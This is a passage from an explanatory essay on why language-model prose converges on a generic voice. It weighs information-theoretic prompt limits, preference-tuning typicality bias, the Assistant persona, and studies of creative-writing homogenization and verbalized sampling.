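A more careful claim is that vague prompts leave more entropy than informative ones. Zhang, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting the Unknown*, prove a theorem to this effect for an idealised model that works out the task $T$ from the prompt, settles on the content $C$ of a reply, and then puts it into words. In simplified notation, their bound is

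$$H(Y \mid X) \le H(T \mid X) + H(C \mid T) + H(Y \mid C)$$

The first term is uncertainty about the task, which a more informative prompt reduces. The middle term reflects the model's imperfections. The last term covers inherently random tasks, such as tossing a coin, and the many ways to word the same content.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on 100 multiple-choice questions from medical exams. They deleted increasing amounts of the background in each question and sampled 100 answers at a temperature of 1. As they deleted more, accuracy fell and the entropy of the answers rose. More background could also make up for a weaker model. Gemma2 27B with the full background did better than GPT-4o-mini with up to 80 percent of it.

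Unlike an exam question, however, a request for a story has no single right answer. Zhang and colleagues also treat different wordings of the same content as redundancy, which they consider generally harmless, but wording is much of a novelist's work. They note that a prompt can reduce the uncertainty about wording by specifying a style. Their result predicts that vague prompts lead to more varied replies, so it does not support the complaint that such replies all sound alike.

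An extra detail $D$ can't raise entropy on average, since $H(Y \mid X, D) \le H(Y \mid X)$, but a particular detail can. Zhang and colleagues found that irrelevant information increased uncertainty. In *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025), more specific prompts generally narrowed the output when models wrote news, while more complex prompts could widen it on a task that involved negation. Vague prompts can also leave very little variety. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), vaguer coding tasks led to more varied programs on average, but on one benchmark all ten samples behaved identically for 50 to 73 percent of the vague tasks, depending on the model and benchmark version.

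### Pointing to a voice the model already knows

A few words can retrieve something much larger that the model has already learned. Shannon illustrated the principle with a passage of 129 characters. A person guessed 89 of them correctly, and Shannon replaced each of those with a dash. An imaginary, mathematically identical twin of that person could restore the whole passage from the shortened text, because the twin would make the same guesses at the same points.

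An author's name works similarly. Choosing one author from a million takes about 20 bits, though explaining Emily Dickinson's style to someone who had never read her poems might take many pages. The bound of $H(X)$ still holds, because bits measure how many alternatives can be told apart with a prompt, not how much text each alternative stands for. Sixty bits can distinguish about $10^{18}$ alternatives, far more than the voices anyone could name.

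Lack of room in the prompt is therefore a poor explanation for a default voice. "Write a blog post about sleep" specifies only the topic and the form. Adding "as a ship's log" takes 16 more characters, including the space before it, and rules out almost every ordinary blog post. This only works for voices that the model has learned and that the writer can identify briefly, so naming an unpublished novelist would not help.

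*Prompts, Complex LLM Answers, and Information Theory (Something from Nothing?)* (2025), a blog post that reproduces a conversation with a chatbot, gives a popular version of this idea. The chatbot calls the prompt "an address, not a container" and compares it to coordinates in Google Earth, where a few numbers bring up a detailed image. The blogger objects that the same coordinates always show the same place, whereas one prompt can lead to many different texts. The chatbot agrees. A prompt leaves a large range of possible texts, and sampling picks one of them.

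### Drafts, memory and Gwern's count

The inequality assumes that the writer's influence ends with the prompt. In practice a writer may ask for several drafts and keep the best. If $K$ is the number of the chosen draft out of $n$, the bound becomes

$$I(Z;Y_K) \le I(Z;X) + \log_2 n$$

Choosing one of $n$ drafts adds at most $\log_2 n$ bits, because the choice has only $n$ possible outcomes. With fifty drafts, that is at most about 5.6 bits. Bennett Miller's selection of twenty images from a hundred thousand adds at most about 270 bits, or fewer than 14 per image.

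Choosing among drafts also can't take the output far from what the model tends to produce. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that if someone always keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ drafts, the KL divergence from the distribution of kept drafts to the model's own distribution is at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ nats. For fifty drafts, that is 2.9 nats, or 4.2 bits. If the voice a writer wants appears in one draft in a million, about one in 20,000 batches of fifty will contain it.

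Information about the writer can also reach the model by other routes, such as memory of earlier conversations or a folder of past work. If $M$ stands for this material, the bound is $I(Z;X,M)$, which can be much larger than $I(Z;X)$. Twelve thousand characters of someone's essays hold roughly 12,000 bits. Many of those bits concern the essays' topics, but some concern how the person writes. Mguni and colleagues suggest memory and images as ways around the limits of the prompt. *Structured Intent as a Protocol-Like Communication Layer* (2026), which applies the chain from intent to prompt to output, notes that the assumption that output depends only on the prompt still needs an experimental test.

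The essayist Gwern counts such contributions for a single picture in *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*. The picture, made with the image generator Midjourney, shows a staring eye in a jar and illustrates an error page on Gwern's website. Gwern estimates the most that each step could have added:

| Step | Basis of the estimate | Bits, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Personalising the generator | Over 9,000 ratings of images | 13 |
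| Style reference | One of perhaps 1,000 | 9 |
| Text prompt | About 40 characters at under 0.5 bits each | 20 |
| Selection | 5 to 10 rounds of choosing from 4 samples | 20 |
| Editing | Erasing about a ninth of the image | 2.1 |
| Enlarging | Choice of two methods | 1 |
| Total | | 65 |

By the same method, a blogger who takes the first image from a prompt of one to three words adds fewer than 10 bits. Gwern's picture holds about six times as much information, but Gwern guesses it took closer to a hundred times the effort. The text prompt supplies less than a third of that information, so a bound based on the prompt alone would miss most of what Gwern contributed.

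The individual numbers are unreliable. Thirteen bits isn't a true upper limit. It is roughly $\log_2 9{,}000$, the information in picking one item out of 9,000, but 9,000 separate choices between two images could hold up to 9,000 bits, even if few of those bits affect any one picture. More bits don't guarantee a better picture, since 65 coin flips also supply 65 bits. Gwern predicts that people will like images more as their maker adds information, and suggests testing this by showing people versions from different stages of the work, but reports no such test.

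### What a reader can learn

A text can inform its reader without carrying much of the writer's intent. Someone who types "explain how vaccines work" may know nothing about vaccines. The facts in the answer come from the training data, and the inequality doesn't limit how much the reader learns from them. The inequality matters more when the reader wants something that only the writer knows. Bob's manager needed to know what was wrong with Bob's computer, which a model couldn't have learned from any amount of training data.

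Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, propose a way to measure the user's share of a text. They calculate the text's surprisal twice, once without the prompt, $I(y)$, and once with it, $I(y \mid x)$, and define the human share as

$$\varphi = \frac{I(y) - I(y \mid x)}{I(y)}$$

If the prompt lowers a text's surprisal from 300 bits to 240, the prompt's share of the information is 20 percent. In tests with Llama-3 and Mixtral on news articles, poems, and paper and patent abstracts, the share was highest when the model polished a human text, lower when it wrote from a summary, and lower still when it had only a title. The share also fell when outputs were longer or the temperature was higher. Human judges agreed with the measure on 97.4 percent of 1,000 pairs, although the researchers left out pairs with similar scores.

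They also scored real ChatGPT conversations. A request to rewrite a story in the second person received 92.86 percent. A request for a 50-word description of an animal that is half elephant and half mouse received 16.14 percent, so by this measure the model supplied most of the description.

If a model always gave the same reply to a certain prompt, $I(y \mid x)$ would be zero and the measure would put the human share at 100 percent, even for a six-word prompt and a long, bland essay. Unlike true mutual information, this measure can attribute more bits to a prompt than the prompt holds, because Xie and colleagues compare the reply with what the model would write without any prompt, rather than with its average over all the prompts people send. The share therefore reflects how much more predictable the prompt made the text, and much of that predictability can come from the model's own habits.

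Details can be unpredictable without being informative. Gwern points out that storing a careless AI image exactly may take many bits, because nobody could guess every meaningless squiggle. But a viewer who has guessed the prompt, say "a happy dog", has little left to learn from the image. The same could be true of an essay with unpredictable wording if every paragraph makes the expected point.

### The value of computation

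The data processing inequality also ignores how much computation an observer would need. A 300-digit number completely determines its prime factors, so in Shannon's theory a list of the factors adds no information. Someone who can't factor the number would still learn a great deal from the list. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) attributes such puzzles partly to the assumption that observers have unlimited computing power. It proposes a measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, and shows that computation can create information in this sense. Pimentel and Cotterell's *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) also proves that the inequality does not hold for a measure of the information that a learner with limited data can use.

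The blogger Nottingham replies that these results take the processing step for granted. In one of Pimentel and Cotterell's examples, a function subtracts the true average from the data, which helps a learner who doesn't know that average. But whoever chose the function had to know the average, so the function added that information. Language models similarly bring what they learned from enormous amounts of text to every prompt.

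Nottingham's reply works for that example, but not for every case. A simple program that factors numbers by trying one divisor after another contains no facts about any particular number, yet its answer is useful to someone who couldn't find the factors alone. A model that works on a short brief for a long time may likewise find a better structure or detect a contradiction. This can improve the essay without further input from the writer, but it can't reveal a preference that neither the prompt nor the context hints at. If a writer is equally likely to want a text for children or for adults, the model still has a one-half chance of guessing correctly after an hour of computation.

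## The view that post-training makes the default voice

A rival view holds that a model's prose is generic because developers trained it to write that way, and that a short prompt gets this voice only because it doesn't specify another. Post-training might reward a model for pleasing as many users as possible, though nothing in information theory implies such a reward. A model trained this way would do best by answering almost any open-ended request in a popular style. On this view, a thousand-word prompt that never mentions style would get the same voice as a short one.

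### Distance from an author

Joe Stech, who edits a yearly science fiction anthology, argues for this view in *The Information Theory Behind Why AI Writing Sucks* (2026), a guest essay on the website of the AI detection company Pangram. Stech treats an author's voice as a probability distribution over choices such as vocabulary and pacing. Readers recognise the voice by unusual choices that the author makes consistently. Stech proposes measuring how far a model is from an author by the KL divergence $D(P_{\text{author}}\,\|\,Q_{\text{model}})$, the average extra surprisal of the author's text for someone who expects the model's distribution instead of the author's.

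Suppose a fifth of an author's sentences are fragments, compared with 2 percent of a model's. If each sentence is independent, this habit alone adds

$$0.2\log_2\frac{0.2}{0.02} + 0.8\log_2\frac{0.8}{0.98} \approx 0.43 \text{ bits}$$

per sentence, so the divergence grows with the length of the text. For a base model it can stay small. If its distribution is a mixture of many voices and the author's has a share $w$, the divergence can't exceed $\log_2(1/w)$ however long the text is, because the text itself soon reveals whose voice it is. For a share of one in a million, the limit is about 20 bits, which the model that avoids fragments exceeds after 47 sentences. No real base model contains every author's exact voice, but the calculation supports Stech's point that a wide distribution can approximate almost any author and a narrow one can't.

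But a large divergence doesn't mean a model is generic. Ursula K. Le Guin's distribution would also differ greatly from Ted Chiang's, though neither writer is generic. Stech's measure captures how closely a model matches a style, but not how varied its output is.

### Ratings of 5 and 2

Stech thinks preference tuning pushes models towards an "Annotator Consensus Dialect", which differs from the statistical average of English. One rater might give distinctive prose 5 out of 5 and another 2, while both give a symmetrical, heavily hedged response 4. Stech concludes that the safest way to maximise expected reward is to "collapse variance" and compares the result to hotel lobby decor.

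But the standard training objective maximises average reward and doesn't penalise variance itself. The distinctive text loses because its average is 3.5. If the second rater had given it 3.5 instead of 2, its average would be 4.25 and it would beat the hedged text's 4, even though the raters still disagreed. Preference data also often consists of comparisons rather than scores, with a rater picking the better of two responses. The first rater would then pick the distinctive text and the second the hedged one, which gives neither an advantage.

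Disagreement can still favour bland prose when people with opposite tastes find the same compromise acceptable. Suppose one reader gives a comic monologue 5, a formal report 1 and a friendly advice column 4, while another gives the monologue 1, the report 5 and the column 4. The advice column has the highest average, 4 against 3 for each of the others, although it is neither reader's favourite.

*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) shows a similar effect with two simulated raters, one who preferred short texts and one who preferred long ones. A model trained on their pooled comparisons produced medium-length texts much more often than models tuned for either length. This happened because the training method treats all comparisons as if one person had made them. When the comparisons did come from a single rater, who liked both short and long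 texts but disliked medium ones, the model learned to produce both.

Stech predicts that a post-trained model's distribution will be much closer to corporate communications than to literary fiction, but hasn't tested this and knows of no published measurement. The result would depend heavily on the prompts, since requests for office emails should produce something close to corporate prose. A fair test would give the same prompts to a model before and after preference tuning.

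### Familiar text as a tiebreaker

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose a more precise mechanism in *Verbalized Sampling*. They report that when asked for a joke about coffee, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all told the one about the coffee that files a police report because it got mugged. Many other coffee jokes are about as good, so quality alone can't explain the choice. The researchers suggest that raters tend to prefer familiar text, and that training turns this mild preference into a strong one.

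Their derivation starts from the usual objective of preference tuning, which Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, also uses as the general formulation:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $r(x,y)$ is the reward for text $y$ in response to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model, such as the base model. The number $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the reference. The best possible solution is

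$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute this expression back into the objective, which becomes $\beta \ln Z(x) - \beta D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is best when $\pi = \pi^*$.

The solution multiplies each text's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Two jokes with the same reward get the same factor, so their relative odds don't change. A model trained on accurate ratings would therefore keep the base model's variety among equally good jokes.

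Zhang, Yu and colleagues then add a preference for familiar text, which they call *typicality bias*. They use the text's log-probability under the reference model to represent familiarity, and a number $\alpha$ for the strength of the preference:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

They also include a noise term, which depends only on the prompt and cancels out. Substituting this reward into the solution gives

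$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Any positive $\alpha$ makes $\gamma$ greater than 1, which widens the gaps between probabilities. Among equally good texts, this works like sampling at temperature $1/\gamma$, except that it applies to whole texts instead of single tokens. The table shows the effect on three equally good jokes.

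| Joke | Reference model | $\gamma = 2$ | $\gamma = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most familiar | 0.500 | 0.658 | 0.919 |
| Less familiar | 0.300 | 0.237 | 0.071 |
| Least familiar | 0.200 | 0.105 | 0.009 |

At $\gamma = 5$, the entropy drops from 1.49 bits to 0.45. A better joke can still overcome the bias. To become as likely as the most familiar joke, the least familiar one needs a true reward that is higher by $0.92\beta$ without the bias and by $1.83\beta$ at $\gamma = 2$.

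The formula can favor a less common voice if that voice's replies are concentrated in fewer texts. Suppose 60 percent of the reference model's replies are in a loose, varied voice, spread evenly over 1,000 texts, and 40 percent are in a formulaic voice, spread evenly over 100. Each formulaic text is then more probable than each varied one, and at $\gamma = 2$ the formulaic voice's share rises from 40 to 82 percent. Typicality bias can therefore turn a minority style into the default, which fits Stech's claim that the result isn't average English.

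$\gamma$ doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. A longer prompt changes which texts are likely under the reference model, but training sharpens the new distribution too. If a user rules out the most familiar joke, the other two have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 under the reference model, and 0.88 and 0.12 at $\gamma = 5$. The next most familiar joke becomes the default, much as Claude switched to Space Grotesk when its instructions ruled out Inter.

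Better estimates of the raters' preferences wouldn't remove the effect, because the bias is part of what they prefer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that it persists even as preference data grows.

Training can also narrow outputs without any typicality bias. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to maximising average reward and argues that the KL penalty only opposes the pressure this creates. Suppose two answers earn rewards of 5 and 4. Without a penalty, the best solution always gives the first answer. With a penalty of $\beta = 1$ and equal starting odds, it gives the first answer about 73 percent of the time. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the answer's current probability. Each answer would then appear in proportion to its reward, here 56 and 44 percent of the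 time.

### How much raters prefer familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs, each with two responses to the same prompt that had equal correctness ratings. They calculated each response's average log-probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict which response in a pair had the higher helpfulness rating.

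The more familiar response tended to win, with estimates for $\alpha$ of 0.57 and 0.65. A response one standard deviation more familiar than its rival was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to win than one that was one standard deviation less familiar. But equally correct responses can differ in quality. The more predictable one may also have been clearer, and the regression would count a reasonable preference for clarity as typicality bias. The test also concerned helpfulness, which isn't what readers mainly want from a story.

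These estimates can't go straight into the formula for $\gamma$. The derivation uses the log-probability of the whole text, but the regression uses the average per token. For a text of $n$ tokens, the exponent becomes

$$\gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{n\beta}$$

With $\alpha = 0.57$, $\beta = 0.1$ and a text of 200 tokens, $\gamma$ is about 1.03, whereas the original formula would give 6.7. If the three options in the table were texts of that length, their probabilities would be 0.505, 0.299 and 0.197, so the model would not collapse onto one of them. The same bias could still push a model towards more predictable kinds of prose. If one voice is 0.4 nats per token more predictable than another, its odds rise by a factor of $e^{0.57 \times 0.4/0.1}$, or about ten. The measurement is therefore better evidence for a shift in voice than for constant repetition of one text.

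In a broader check, Zhang, Yu and colleagues ran five base models on four preference datasets. The models gave the preferred response a higher probability in 52 to 62 percent of pairs, depending on the model and dataset. Agreement was lowest for human comparisons of summaries, at 52 to 56 percent. For a dataset labeled by GPT-4, it was 58 to 60 percent. But this check didn't match responses for correctness, so some of the agreement may be because good answers are more probable.

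The model that learns to judge answers from raters' choices may exaggerate the bias in their taste. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces biases of such models to their training data and concludes that standard training magnifies subtle quirks in that data. As a remedy, the paper adds comparisons to the data in which the response with the quirk loses.

Developers also increasingly use language models as raters, as Song notes. If post-training made these models prefer predictable prose, they might pass that preference on to the models they rate. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested for such a preference in two open families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. At each stage of training, a model chose the better story in 200 pairs written by the other family.

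Post-training made the models' own stories more predictable but barely changed which stories they chose as judges. The two stories in an average pair differed in predictability by 0.3 to 0.4 nats per token. OLMo-2's base model was about 2.3 percentage points more likely to choose the more predictable story, while Zephyr's base model showed no such preference. After post-training, no judge's estimated preference for predictable stories rose by as much as one point, although the data can't exclude a rise of up to 2.7 points on an average pair. The $\alpha$ of 0.57 from HelpSteer would shift the choice by about 6 points for a difference of 0.4 nats, but HelpSteer used different texts and a different question.

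Another problem was that training made the judges more sensitive to a story's length and to which story came first. When asked which story was more creative, one Zephyr judge picked a version with the words scrambled over the original 87 percent of the time. These models are far smaller than the judges that leading companies can use, but the result shows that a model's ratings can reward something other than the quality they are meant to measure.

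*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that supervised fine-tuning, which comes before preference tuning, has no built-in tendency to narrow a model's voice. Depending on the model and dataset, outputs were less or more varied than the target. Whether this stage narrows the voice therefore depends partly on how varied the example answers are.

### The Assistant as a character

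A different account treats the default voice as a character's voice. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set it out for Anthropic in *The Persona Selection Model*, crediting the idea to earlier writers. To predict a speech or a forum post, a model has to represent something about the person who wrote it, so during pre-training it learns to imitate many people and fictional characters. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the *Assistant*, and the model writes the Assistant's side of the conversation.

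On this account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that reply, so training a model on one habit can also produce related ones. Marks and colleagues cite a model that was trained to use archaic bird names and, as a result, also stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. The training had apparently led the model to take on a character from the past.

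A voice could arise in the same way, even if no rater ever chose it. *LLMs roleplay characters*, a forum post, suggests that companies wanted a cheerful, helpful assistant that could not embarrass them, and left the model to infer what kind of person behaves like that. The model apparently settled on someone who "talks in customer service voice all the time". Such a voice would be generic because of the character's job, whether or not it resembled the average of the training text.

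Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this character inside the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote instructions for 275 roles, from editor and lawyer to ghost and leviathan, and had each model answer 240 questions in every role. They averaged each model's internal activity over its responses in each role and looked for the main directions in which the roles differed. They also recorded each model's activity when it answered the questions as itself.

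In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professional roles, such as reviewer and consultant. The default Assistant lay 3 percent of the range from the professional end. On the next nine directions it lay much closer to the middle. An average of all the characters would have been near the middle on the main direction too. The role most similar to the Assistant across the models was "generalist", while "poet" was among the least similar for Gemma and Qwen.

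The Assistant's position depends, however, on the list of roles, which Claude Sonnet 4 helped to develop. Among office workers alone, it might look quite average. The directions also accounted for only 19 to 34 percent of the variation in the models' activity during ordinary chats. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the responses, and syntax is a large part of style. Their study places the Assistant among other characters but doesn't show that its character determines the rhythm of its paragraphs.

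Lu and colleagues' findings also complicate the claim that post-training creates the voice. When they ran the base version of Gemma on the trained model's responses, they found nearly the same main directions. Apparently the model had already learned to distinguish consultants from bards in pre-training, and post-training then set its default somewhere between them. *From Simulation to Enaction* says that post-training typically trains only the Assistant's outputs, not other characters' lines. This could explain how a model acquires a strong default without losing the ability to write in other voices. Lu and colleagues describe the models as only loosely tethered to the Assistant. Coding and how-to questions kept them close to it, but emotional conversations and questions about the model's own nature drew them away.

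Typicality bias and the character account make somewhat different predictions. If raters push every model towards the most familiar text, models from different companies should converge, as they did on the coffee joke. If each company trains its own character, the models should differ in manner. Lu and colleagues found some differences of this kind. Traits such as "calm" and "methodical" were closest to Gemma's Assistant, while "diplomatic" and "supportive" were among the closest to Llama's. Both accounts could be true, since models with different manners can still tell the same joke.

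Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains, and their evidence mostly concerns beliefs, traits and expressions of emotion. They also suggest that models may copy the emotional language of earlier AI assistants, which now appears in the training data. If the same holds for style, a recent base model may have learned the Assistant's voice before its own post-training.

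### A reward for goblins

Developers also shape a model's manner directly through *character training*. The RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* explains that this practice uses the same algorithms as the rest of post-training, along with steps such as removing stock phrases like "Certainly" from the training data. It describes the subject as largely unexplored in public research as of mid-2026, so outsiders know little about how the leading companies choose a voice.

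OpenAI has described one case in which this went wrong. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures increasingly often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit to training for "Nerdy", one of several personalities that ChatGPT users could select. A reward meant to identify good answers in that personality had accidentally favoured creature metaphors.

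According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions, so its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. The remaining third appeared in responses to users who hadn't chosen that personality, because a feedback loop in training had spread the habit. OpenAI has since withdrawn the personality and removed the reward.

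The goblin case is direct evidence that a reward can put a recognisable habit into a model's default voice. A lack of information in the prompt doesn't explain why a model would mention goblins, and neither does a preference for familiar text. However, a single odd metaphor is much easier to trace than a generally bland style.

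## The view that a little context is enough

Others accept that short prompts lead to similar prose but think the sameness largely disappears once the user gives the model something to work from. The forum post *LLMs and Literature* presents a passage of strange model-written prose as a counterexample. It argues that critics who ignore how people use the models judge "a very narrow slice of what these systems actually do".

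Ghods, Liu and colleagues make the most detailed case for this view in *Evidence Against LLM Homogenization in Creative Writing*. They wrote the paper for a class at Princeton to settle a dispute between Ted Chiang, who thinks models average other writers' choices, and computer scientists there, who reject this on theoretical grounds.

### Matching human text instead of averaging it

The theoretical argument concerns the goal of pre-training, which is to lower the *cross-entropy*. This is the average surprisal of human text for someone who expects the model's distribution. If $P$ is the distribution of human text and $Q$ is the model's, then

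$$-\sum_w P(w)\log_2 Q(w) = H(P) + D(P\,\|\,Q)$$

Training can't change $H(P)$, the entropy of human text, so it can only lower the cross-entropy by shrinking the KL divergence. If human writers chose words in the proportions of the earlier "The night was" example, a model that matched them would have a cross-entropy of 1.5 bits. The version that gives "dark" a probability of 0.8 would have 1.82 bits, and a model that always wrote "dark" would have an infinite cross-entropy. The objective therefore penalises a model for always making the most ordinary choice.

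Ghods and colleagues claim this only for single tokens and say that theory offers little guidance about whole stories. The divergence for a whole text is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so a model with perfect token probabilities would also write each kind of story as often as people do. But an average error of 0.01 bits per token adds up to 10 bits over 1,000 tokens, and the model would then typically give a human story about a thousandth of its true probability. Some kinds of story could become very rare even though the model predicts each token well.

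*Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) found a gap of this kind in models including the base model Pythia. In one comparison, 71 percent of the two-word sequences in the training data were distinct, compared with 57 to 58 percent in text generated by plain sampling without truncation. The theoretical argument also applies only to base models, whereas Ghods and colleagues tested assistants, which had been post-trained for other goals.

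### Reddit stories with and without an opening

Ghods and colleagues collected human stories of 500 to 2,000 words from two Reddit forums. They took up to ten stories for each of 100 prompts on r/WritingPrompts, where users respond to a short premise, and 100 standalone stories from r/shortstories. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Large then wrote stories from the same prompts and continued the standalone stories from the halfway point, at a temperature of 0.8.

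The table shows two of their measures. *Distinct pairs* is the share of two-word sequences in a collection that differ from one another. *Style variance* is how much the texts vary in features such as punctuation, parts of speech and sentence structure. For both measures, higher values mean more variety.

| Writer | Distinct pairs, bare prompt | Style variance, bare prompt | Distinct pairs, half a story given | Style variance, half a story given |
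|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.85 | 2.11 | 0.74 | 1.49 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 2.18 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 1.67 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 2.40 |
| Mistral Large | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 1.98 |

With a bare prompt, human stories were more varied than the models' on every measure of wording and style, with more than four times the style variance of any model. With half a story to continue, all four models had higher style variance than the humans. The humans still scored slightly higher on distinct word pairs and on distinct three-word sequences, where they scored 0.96 against 0.90 to 0.94 for the models.

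The researchers also compared the stories using *embeddings*, lists of numbers that place texts with similar content close together. The models' stories from bare prompts were more alike than the human stories, but the continuations were about as varied as the human stories. Embeddings can also pick up style, so the researchers had GPT-4o reduce each standalone story and continuation to its key points and compared those. They again found no clear difference, although the number of groups the method found changed greatly with its settings.

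Ghods and colleagues call the sameness a "cold-start problem". Giving the models 30 or 70 percent of a story instead of half barely changed how varied their vocabulary was. They report that random words raised diversity as effectively as human-written context. They left the question of whether random words alone, with no story opening, could make models as varied as people for later work.

The shortest opening was 30 percent of a story, or 150 to 600 words, which is hardly "a little" context. The two conditions also differ in more than the amount of context. In the first, several stories answer the same prompt, while in the second, each continuation has its own human opening. A model that continues a ghost story and a story about a divorce will produce texts on different subjects even if its voice never changes. A fairer test would have ten people and ten runs of a model continue the same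 opening.

The style variance is also suspicious, because it would be surprising if models varied their style more than the writers whose stories they were continuing. For the three models tested at every length, it ranged from 2.5 to 3.5 with 30 percent of a story, from 1.7 to 2.4 with half, and from 2.7 to 3.9 with 70 percent. This fall and rise is hard to explain by the amount of context. Text length may partly explain these figures. If one word in ten is an adjective, chance alone gives the measured rate a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points in texts of 1,000 words, but 1.7 points in texts of 300. A set of short continuations can therefore look more varied than a set of long ones by the same writer.

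According to a program that scores emotional words, all four models wrote positive stories more often than people did, both from bare prompts and when continuing a given opening. About 30 percent of the human stories had a negative tone.

Ghods and colleagues are cautious about the result. They write that context reduced the sameness "below a level detectable by our metrics", and a note on the first page describes the paper as deliberately provocative and as better evidence of flaws in the metrics than of any general finding about homogenization.

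### Longer openings and a better measure of style

The result for bare prompts has held up with other models and methods. D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared stories by ten models with human stories from r/WritingPrompts, using human judges and three automatic methods. The models' stories were consistently more alike than the human ones, and neither raising the temperature nor telling the models what to avoid made much difference.

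Later work gives less support to the result for continuations. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the open model OLMo 32B the first 40, 60, 80 or 90 percent of human stories. They used 3,023 stories from The New Yorker, 230 that recruited writers had produced in workshops, and 100 from a public website. They compared style using embeddings designed to ignore content, which avoids one of the problems Ghods and colleagues faced.

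After post-training, the model's continuations still varied less in style than the human endings. The clear differences in style between human stories from the three sources shrank by more than 90 percent in the continuations. The model also moved between topics more evenly. In its continuations of the New Yorker stories, the size of the jumps from one sentence to the next varied 22 percent less than in the human text.

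This is strong evidence that even most of a story isn't always enough context to change a model's voice. But it comes from one family of models, and a more capable model might follow the style of an opening more closely. The experiment also had the models continue a story, so it doesn't show what happens when a user describes the style they want.

### One request at four levels of constraint

*Prompt Mass*, a blog post, makes the case for context with a worked example. It defines a prompt's "mass" as how far the prompt, rather than the model's training, determines the final text. Length is only a rough guide, because a short prompt can settle more of the important decisions than a long one. The blogger asked Gemini 3 Pro for two sentences on what makes a good prompt and added more direction each time:

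| What the prompt contained | What the model wrote |
|---|---|
| Only the topic | Advice about tone, audience, format and examples, none of which the blogger had mentioned |
| The main claim, that constraints shape the output | The claim, with phrases such as "high-utility result" |
| The purpose of the post and an explanation in terms of a balance between model and prompt | The explanation, as "a negotiation" in which the user can "tip the scales" |
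| The opening of the post and a request for a subtle physics metaphor | A passage about a scale, weight and gravity |

The example shows that a model can take a claim, an argument and a metaphor from its prompt, but not how reliably, because the blogger printed one output for each prompt and judged the outputs without a blind comparison. Each step also added several things at once, so the effect of the metaphor can't be separated from that of the pasted opening.

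The outputs also changed more in content than in style. The last two both start with "Every AI-generated", followed by an abstract comparison, and both end by contrasting generic results with the user's intent. The blogger had specified an argument and a metaphor but never asked for plain or informal prose. So the example doesn't show whether more context about the content changes the voice.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

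Some prompts include a direct request for variety. The best-known method is *verbalized sampling*, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed to counter the effect of raters' preference for familiar text. The instruction is to write five possible responses, each with a numerical probability, and to sample them at random from the full distribution. Another version limits the responses to those with a probability below 0.10. The user's request, such as "Write a short story about a bear", stays the same.

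On this view, a narrowed model gives the most typical reply, but which reply is typical depends on the request. When a user asks for a joke, the most typical reply is the most familiar joke. When the user asks for several jokes with their probabilities, the most typical reply is a range of jokes similar to the range the model learned in pre-training. In one check, Claude 4 Sonnet listed US states with probabilities. Averaged over ten trials, the probabilities were close to each state's frequency in a large collection of training text, with a KL divergence of 0.12. Direct requests for a state kept producing the same few answers, such as California and Texas.

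Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested the method on models that included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. For poems, stories and jokes, it raised diversity in embeddings to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of direct requests. Human judges also rated pairs of outputs from 1 for very similar to 4 for very dissimilar:

| Task | Direct request | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
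| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

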